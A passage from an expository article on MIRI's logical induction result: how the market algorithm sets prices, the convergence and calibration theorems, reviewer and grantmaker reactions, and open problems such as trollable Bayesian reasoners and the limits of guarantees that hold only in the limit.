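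The trader therefore has to limit its unsettled bets. If it waits for each sentence to be settled before selling another, it never has more than $0.50 at risk on open bets, and after 1,000 settled sales it should be about $199 ahead. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor had spaced predictions the same way to handle late feedback. The trader must also be fast, so in the paper's proof it spends only a limited number of steps checking whether the deductive process has settled an old bet, and treats the bet as open if the check doesn't finish.

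### How to set prices that no trader can exploit

The program has to set each day's prices to account for how traders will respond to them. If traders' orders could jump as prices changed, there might be no price that kept a trader from profiting. For example, the sentence "today's price of this sentence is below 0.50" is true if its price is below 0.50 and false otherwise. A trader who buys one share below 0.50 and sells one share otherwise makes money at every price. If the trader's orders must vary continuously with the price, they have to pass through zero between buying and selling, and at that price the trader does not trade.

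The algorithm first finds prices for a single trader. Suppose that the trader's strategy today involves k sentences. For any list of k prices p, let T(p) be the number of shares of each sentence it would buy, with sales counted as negative. Adjust each price by the rule

new price = max(0, min(1, p + T(p))).

This raises the price of whatever the trader buys, lowers the price of whatever it sells, and keeps every price between 0 and 1. Since the rule is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a list of prices that the rule leaves unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only sentences priced at 1 and sells only sentences priced at 0, and neither trade can make a profit in any world. For example, if a trader orders 0.301 − p shares of a sentence when its price is p, at a price of 0.50 it sells 0.199 shares. The rule then moves the price to 0.301, where the trader stops trading.

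A program can't always find such a point exactly, but it can search lists of rational prices until it finds a list at which the trader gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n in any world. The trader then gains less than $1 over all days.

Next, the algorithm combines all efficient traders into one. It lists them by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit, and a program that runs out of time makes no trade that day. For each trader k and each whole number b, the algorithm makes a copy with a budget of b dollars. If the trader's past trades have lost b dollars or more in some world that was plausible at the time, the copy stops trading. Otherwise, it scales down the day's order as needed so that its total loss cannot exceed b dollars in any plausible world. A trader that exploits the market has some limit on its losses, so a copy with a large enough budget makes all the same trades.

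The combined trader multiplies the orders from the copy of trader k with budget b by a weight of 2^(−k−b), then adds up the results. Only the first n traders take part on day n. For each, the program can compute a budget above which the limit has no effect, so all copies with larger budgets make the same trades and the infinite sum reduces to a finite one. Together, the weighted copies can lose at most $2, which is the sum of b · 2^(−k−b) over all k and b.

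Each day, the algorithm sets prices that keep the combined trader's total gains below $1. If any efficient trader exploited the market, one of its copies would too. That copy's gains would have no upper bound even after being multiplied by a fixed weight, and the other copies could lose no more than $2 in total, so the combined trader would also exploit the market. The prices prevent this, so no efficient trader can exploit the market. This proves that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process.

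### What follows from the criterion

The theorems hold for every logical inductor, not only the one constructed above. They assume that the axioms are consistent and that the deductive process eventually rules out exactly the worlds that contradict the axioms. In the statements below, a sequence of sentences is efficient if a program can print the nth sentence in time polynomial in n.

- For every sentence φ, the prices P_n(φ) converge, and their limits form a coherent assignment. If a price kept moving between a low and a high value, a trader could buy low and sell high for ever.
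- If φ_1, φ_2, and so on is an efficient sequence of theorems, P_n(φ_n) → 1, however long the proofs are. For an efficient sequence of refutable sentences, P_n(φ_n) → 0.
- If k efficient sequences are such that, for every n, the axioms prove that exactly one of the k nth sentences is true, their prices on day n add up to 1 in the limit.
- Suppose that the axioms settle every sentence in an efficient sequence, and that no strategy for picking sentences from it finds a subset whose frequency of truth differs from p in the limit. Then P_n(φ_n) → p. The strategies that count here are those that assign each sentence a weight between 0 and 1, using the same continuous formulas and time limit as a trader, with weights that add up to infinity.

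The fourth theorem gives the Benford frequency if the Benford sentences look random to such strategies, but nobody has proved that they do. Under the corresponding assumption about late digits of pi, the probability that a digit is a 7 approaches 1/10. A stronger version of the fourth theorem also covers the blocks of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 sentences, by considering only strategies that put a bounded amount of weight on the sentences between one day and a much later one. A logical inductor then learns to assign them probability 1/2, even though the overall fraction of true sentences never converges.

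Every logical inductor is also uniformly coherent. Besides the theorems above, this requires P_n(φ_n) to converge whenever each sentence in an efficient sequence provably implies the next. The limiting probabilities of such sentences never fall as n grows, so they converge. A more general theorem in the paper, about logical relations between sentences, implies that P_n(φ_n) converges to the same limit.

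Sentences that the axioms neither prove nor disprove get limiting probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. If the price of such a sentence went to 0, a trader could buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25 cents, and so on. It would spend no more than $1 in total, but there would always be a plausible world in which all its shares paid out. The limiting probability of such a sentence φ is at least C · 2^(−κ(φ)), where κ(φ) is roughly the length of the shortest program that prints φ and C is a positive constant.

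If the axioms can describe computer programs, the market can also price sentences about its own prices. For the sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is below 0.80", the price on day n converges to 0.80 as n grows, because traders could profit from any clear gap on either side. By another theorem, if f(n) is a day after n, and a program can compute f(n) in time polynomial in f(n), then for any efficient sequence of sentences φ_n, the difference between P_n(φ_n) and the market's expectation on day n of P_f(n)(φ_n) goes to 0. In the limit, the market's prices therefore imply no average rise or fall in its later prices.

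### How long it takes

The polynomial time limit applies to the traders, not to the algorithm that sets the prices. That algorithm may have to check a great many candidate lists of prices, and for each list of k sentences it may have to consider 2^k combinations of truth values. "Logical Induction" gives no overall running time, because that depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and rational numbers. The paper states that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use".

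The logical induction criterion doesn't limit how many days a market can take to recognise a theorem. A logical inductor remains one if all its prices are changed on finitely many days, so it could price every sentence at 0 on day 23. No program can compute in advance how long a logical inductor will take to recognise a theorem, either. Suppose a program could compute, for every φ and ε, a day after which P_n(φ) stays above 1 − ε if φ is a theorem. Someone could then decide whether φ is provable by searching for a proof of φ and, at the same time, for a value of ε and a later day on which the price is 1 − ε or less. If φ is a theorem, only the first search succeeds. If it isn't, its limiting probability is below 1, so the second search succeeds. But no program can decide whether any given sentence is provable from axioms strong enough to describe computation.

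## How the result was judged and what it leaves undone

### Questions from mathematicians

*Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) introduced the paper to readers of the n-Category Café, a blog on mathematics, physics and philosophy. Yuan hoped the theory would clarify the informal probabilistic arguments that mathematicians make about conjectures, such as Boklan and Conway's argument that there are no Fermat primes beyond those already known.

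In the comments, the philosopher David Corfield asked how the theory might apply to a mathematician's reasons for believing a conjecture. Corfield's example was the Poincaré conjecture, on which experts had no consensus until William Thurston proposed a broader conjecture that included it. Evidence for other parts of the broader conjecture then persuaded them that both were true. Corfield expected logical induction to help little here, because nobody can direct the algorithm to look for evidence about one chosen statement.

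Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the paper's authors, replied that a logical inductor does learn some analogies. If a program can quickly list two sequences of hard sentences, and the nth sentences in each are usually both true or both false, the market's prices for each pair come close together, except where the market has a better way to predict the difference. The mathematician Mike Shulman doubted that many real analogies take the form of two matching lists. Benson-Tilsen also argued that if human insight is an efficient procedure, some trader uses it, and the market must eventually predict at least as well. That argument applies to any efficient way of guessing, so it doesn't explain how analogies work.

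John Baez, a mathematical physicist, suggested looking at economists' work on bounded rationality, which takes into account the resources that reasoning uses. Soares hoped that logical induction would lead to a good theory of bounded rationality, but listed how to choose which computations to run as an open question.

In *Is the logical induction result going to be published/presented at a conference?*, a reader asked MIRI about publication and was told that the institute was submitting the result to journals. A shorter presentation, "A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience", appeared in 2017 in the peer-reviewed proceedings of TARK, a conference on rationality and knowledge.

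### What the grant reviewers read

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, arranged a more detailed assessment in 2016 while deciding how much to give MIRI. MIRI selected five recent results, four of them on logical uncertainty: logical induction, a draft by Kosoy on optimal predictors, the paper by Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor on delayed feedback, and "Inductive Coherence". Two technical advisers read each written paper, and seven computer science professors and a graduate student supplied outside reviews.

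None of the outside reviewers saw logical induction. According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI had not yet written it up and had asked for confidentiality, so only program officer Daniel Dewey and one adviser, Christiano, heard a presentation and reviewed it. The published criticisms therefore concern the two papers that led up to it.

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains several objections to "Inductive Coherence". One outside reviewer saw no reason to care about its particular conditions, and pointed out that the algorithm takes doubly exponential time. This reviewer also suspected that no program could compute how close an early answer is to its limit. Logical inductors have the same problem, since no program can compute how long they need to recognise a theorem. Another reviewer wanted natural examples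 in which the algorithm gave sensible probabilities and older algorithms did not. An adviser objected that the conditions let a program be certain of something it has not proved, as long as it would correct itself with more computing time. The adviser thought a system that misses some patterns but is suitably unsure could be safer.

The paper on delayed feedback fared worse. One reviewer found gaps in the proof of its main theorem and thought an expert could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks. Another thought a competent graduate student could do it in a day or two. The first reviewer also asked why the authors had not tried the exponentially weighted average, a standard method that reduces an adviser's weight exponentially as its errors accumulate.

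Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, answered that this method fails when sentences come in ever longer blocks, all true or all false. After a long block of true sentences, the method assigns a probability near 1 to the first sentences of the next block, although that block is equally likely to be all true or all false. Soares accepted that the proof was lax, and Taylor supplied missing steps. On speed, Soares pointed out that existing ideals of induction, such as Solomonoff's, are not computable, so even a doubly exponential algorithm was progress.

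Soares agreed that neither paper was compelling on its own; they were interesting because their methods had been so hard to combine. He thought the deeper disagreement was about how hard it is to make a smarter-than-human system safe without a principled understanding of its reasoning. The reviews could not resolve that disagreement, because it does not depend on the quality of a proof.

Overall, Open Philanthropy found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". It compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 and decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years. MIRI (2016) called the criticisms generally reasonable,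 though it thought some needed a longer conversation.

The assessment of logical induction itself came a year later. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017) cites a "very positive review" of logical induction as a main reason for a grant of $3.75 million over three years. The reviewer was a machine learning researcher who had an outstanding reputation and was interested in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody of that standing as excited about MIRI's technical work. On balance, its advisers' views still left it sceptical of the research, but it now saw a more robust case that the work had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) quotes the passage about the review. The review is evidence that an outside expert could find the result important, but it is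 one anonymous person's opinion.

### What the criterion leaves open

Meanwhile, researchers on the forum were working out how much the logical induction criterion determines. Sam Eisenstat asked whether the average of two logical inductors for the same deductive process is always a logical inductor. Garrabrant found a counterexample.

Let φ_n be the sentence that the first inductor's price for φ_n on day n is below 0.50. That inductor's price for φ_n converges to 0.50. Garrabrant builds the second inductor to withstand a larger class of traders that have enough time to calculate the first inductor's prices and so determine whether φ_n is true. The second inductor's price therefore approaches 1 for the true sentences and 0 for the false ones, so the average of the two prices approaches 0.75 for true sentences and 0.25 for false ones.

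An ordinary trader can't do the calculation but can see the average price. It buys a share when the price is near 0.75, sells one when it is near 0.25, and waits for each bet to settle before making the next. Each bet eventually earns about $0.25, so the trader exploits the averaged market.

Eisenstat also studied which probabilities an inductor can have in the limit, using a variant called a universal inductor. *Universal Inductors* explains that this variant is a probability distribution over infinite bit strings on every day, not only in the limit. It starts with no theorems. To use it for a theory such as Peano arithmetic, one lets each bit stand for a sentence and conditions on the bits for the theorems proved so far. *What are universal inductors again* reviews this procedure.

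Eisenstat proved that if the infinite strings are divided into finitely many groups by their opening bits, and the groups are assigned any positive rational probabilities that add up to 1, then some universal inductor has exactly these probabilities in the limit. The proof adds a trader with a far larger budget than the others. This trader buys when a group's price is below its assigned probability and sells when the price is above it. The result carries over to logical inductors, so a designer can choose the limiting probability of a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute. One of the reviewers of "Inductive Coherence" had asked whether the limits for such sentences mean anything useful, and Eisenstat's proof suggests that the logical induction criterion alone can't give them a meaning.

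This freedom has limits. If no program can find the bits of an infinite string, even by guessing and later correcting itself, every universal inductor gives that exact string probability 0 in the limit. The probabilities also have to keep changing, since *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* rules out any assignment that is the same every day.

The role of logic in the theory is also open to dispute. *itaibn0's shortform* argues that the essential idea is a market that runs forever, with shares that may take arbitrarily long to pay out and participants who use every computable strategy. On this view, the logical sentences attached to the shares are an embellishment. *A measure theoretic generalization of logical induction* supports this reading by replacing sentences with a general space of possibilities, prices with a probability distribution over that space, and the deductive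 process with a shrinking series of sets of possibilities.

### How to update on a calculation

Corfield gave another example on the n-Category Café. A student works out a formula for the curved surface of a cone with its tip cut off, and is 50% confident in it. The student then learns that with the height set to zero, the formula gives the correct area of a flat ring. A correct formula would certainly pass this check. If the student had thought it 10% likely that the formula was wrong but would still pass, their confidence should rise to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%. The student already knew the area of the ring and has learned only the result of a calculation.

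A logical inductor's prices also change after calculations, but the theory has no separate step for updating on a calculation's result. Benson-Tilsen points out in *Open problem* that traders compute many logical facts "behind the scenes" and that their trades then bring these facts into the prices. Once a trader has calculated a digit of pi, we can't sensibly use the market to find what its prices would have been had the digit come out differently.

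This is a problem for an agent that has to keep to a plan. Suppose a reliable predictor offers a deal on a digit of pi that nobody has calculated. If the digit is odd, the agent must pay $100. If it is even, the agent receives $10,000, but only if it would have paid had the digit been odd. Before anyone calculates the digit, being willing to pay is worth $4,950 on average. Once the agent learns that the digit is odd, paying looks like a pure loss. An agent that relies on its latest prices would refuse, so its earlier self would want to bind it in advance. Benson-Tilsen asks for a "thin" prior, a fixed set of starting beliefs that can take account of calculations without absorbing their results. A commenter also worried that some traders might predict badly on purpose to influence what the agent does.

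Benson-Tilsen's *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals* describes one attempt to predict the results of actions an agent might take. Traders receive each possible action and produce a separate set of trades for it. The agent compares the predictions and acts, and the traders are then scored on what they predicted for the action it took. But if the market wrongly predicts that an action will be disastrous, the agent avoids that action and the prediction is never tested. Benson-Tilsen expected the proposal to have this problem.

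### Bayesian reasoners and trolls

A Bayesian reasoner learns from proofs by an explicit rule. It starts with one probability assignment and conditions on each new theorem, so its later beliefs are the ones its earlier self would have endorsed. Demski wanted to keep this property, but in 2016 he proved that it has a drawback. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* contains his proof and a simpler one due mainly to Garrabrant.

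Suppose a program computes the reasoner's probabilities, which obey the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and give no theorem probability 0. Take a sentence φ with a probability strictly between 0 and 1. A "troll" can lower it as follows:

1. Find a theorem ψ whose probability given φ is at most 1/2. One must exist. If every theorem had a probability above 1/2 given φ, every refutable sentence would have one below 1/2, and a program could use the difference to separate the theorems from the refutable sentences. No program can do that.
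2. Show the reasoner a proof of "φ implies ψ", which is a theorem because ψ is.
3. Repeat with the reasoner's new probabilities.

If φ is false, "φ implies ψ" is certainly true. If φ is true, the reasoner gave the implication a probability of at most 1/2. Conditioning on the implication therefore at least halves the odds of φ. A probability of 1/2 falls to at most 1/3, then 1/5, then 1/9, and after ten rounds it is below 0.1%. To raise the probability again, the troll does the same to not-φ. The troll never tells the reasoner anything false. Demski compares this to learning of the Banach–Tarski paradox, a theorem about cutting up a ball and reassembling the pieces into two balls of the same size. Learning of it can make someone doubt the axiom of choice, which is used to prove it.

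Demski had hoped to do better by having the reasoner condition on the existence of a proof of ψ rather than on ψ itself. A more complicated version of the argument applies to this approach too, for a wide variety of sentences. Beliefs about sentences that the axioms leave open may never settle, and beliefs about other sentences can be badly wrong until a proof arrives. Demski's main concern was that a reasoner choosing which proofs to look for might mislead itself in the same way. A logical inductor's prices converge whatever order the theorems come in, but it doesn't get its new prices by conditioning the old ones.

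A remark in a discussion at MIRI suggested a possible fix. Someone who sees only red balls from a ball pit should draw different conclusions depending on whether a person picked them or they came up at random. Similarly, a reasoner could account for how the theorems it sees were chosen. Eisenstat later found a prior that does this, and Demski published it in January 2018.

Like Demski's 2012 prior, this one draws sentences at random and skips contradictions, but it checks for contradictions using only the rules for "and", "or" and "not", which a program can do exactly. It treats the sentences as statements by nature, and each sentence φ has a fixed positive chance m(φ) of being drawn next. When the reasoner sees a proof of ψ, it conditions on ψ being nature's next statement. Its probability for φ is the chance that nature will ever state φ.

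As long as nature's statements settle neither φ nor not-φ, the next one is φ with probability at least m(φ), so the reasoner's probability for φ can't fall below m(φ). By the same argument, it can't rise above 1 − m(not-φ). The reasoner's probability also converges, whatever order the theorems arrive in. This is because each theorem can only rule out more of nature's possible future statements, so the chance of any particular short series of statements converges, and nature will almost certainly state φ or its negation within some limited number of draws.

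But for a long sentence, m(φ) might be one in a million, so these bounds still allow enormous swings before the probability settles. The argument also assumes that theorems are drawn at random, which a real theorem prover doesn't do. It doesn't address learning frequencies, which a logical inductor provably does.

### Guarantees without a deadline

The most persistent objection to logical induction is that its guarantees hold only in the limit. A program that tries every rational number in turn also gets as close as one likes to the solution of an equation, but nobody would choose it over a method that steadily approaches the answer. If the logical induction algorithm were altered to ignore every trader after the first 3↑↑↑3, it would no longer be guaranteed to satisfy the logical induction criterion, but its prices would stay the same for longer than anyone could run it. Satisfying the criterion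 therefore can't be what makes the prices seen in practice good.

Defenders reply that limiting results are common in theoretical computer science, and that proving a logical inductor exists was much harder than proving that a list of all rational numbers comes close to a solution. They add that the algorithm guarantees more than the criterion requires. The combined trader gains less than $1 and the other copies lose at most $2, so the copy of trader k with budget b, whose weight is 2^(−k−b), can never gain more than 3 · 2^(k+b) dollars. With a budget of $1, that limit is $192 for the fifth trader and about $6.6 trillion for the fortieth.

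This limits the total cost of the market's mistakes, though not when they happen. The limit is of little use unless useful traders come early in the list, so defenders suggest listing traders with short programs first. No single limit could cover every trader, because a trader's program can contain any number of facts that the market has not yet had time to work out. The objection is therefore right that the criterion is not a good measure of quality in finite time, but the algorithm is a little better than the criterion suggests.

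Kosoy's optimal predictors put the time limit on the forecaster itself. In this approach, which draws on complexity theory, questions of each size k come from a fixed probability distribution, and f(x) is 1 if the answer to question x is yes and 0 if it is no. A polynomial-time program P is optimal if, for every polynomial-time program Q,

E[(P(x) − f(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(x) − f(x))²] + ε(k),

where E is the average over questions of size k and ε(k) goes to 0 as k grows. Suppose 30.1% of the answers are yes and no fast program can tell which. Always answering 0.5 gives an average squared error of 0.25, while answering 0.301 gives about 0.21. An optimal predictor must therefore learn the frequency, which is how Kosoy's version of the Benford test works.

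The guarantee applies only on average across questions, so the predictor can be badly wrong on rare ones. It also still applies only in the limit. Kosoy's proofs that optimal predictors exist require something extra, such as a short hint for each size of question or a way to generate questions along with their answers. Open Philanthropy's reviewers were divided on the draft.

Another objection is that part of the method was not new. In 2005 Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer published defensive forecasting, in which a forecaster who knows a gambler's strategy picks a probability at which the gambler can't profit. Such a probability exists if the strategy is continuous. Logical induction sets its prices on the same principle. But their forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast, while logical induction also has to value bets that may never be settled.

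Later work has extended the approach from beliefs to decisions. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer consider an agent that faces a series of decisions and uses efficiently computable hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and predicts its reward. A rational agent in their sense tests every such hypothesis infinitely often and follows those whose recommendations yield the predicted rewards. If the digits of pi look random to the agent, it learns to value a bet on one of them at the bet's average payout. Because it judges hypotheses by the rewards they yield, it doesn't need to assign probabilities to logical sentences. Testing requires the agent to keep trying options that look bad, but it also ensures that the agent eventually finds out when a prediction of disaster is false.
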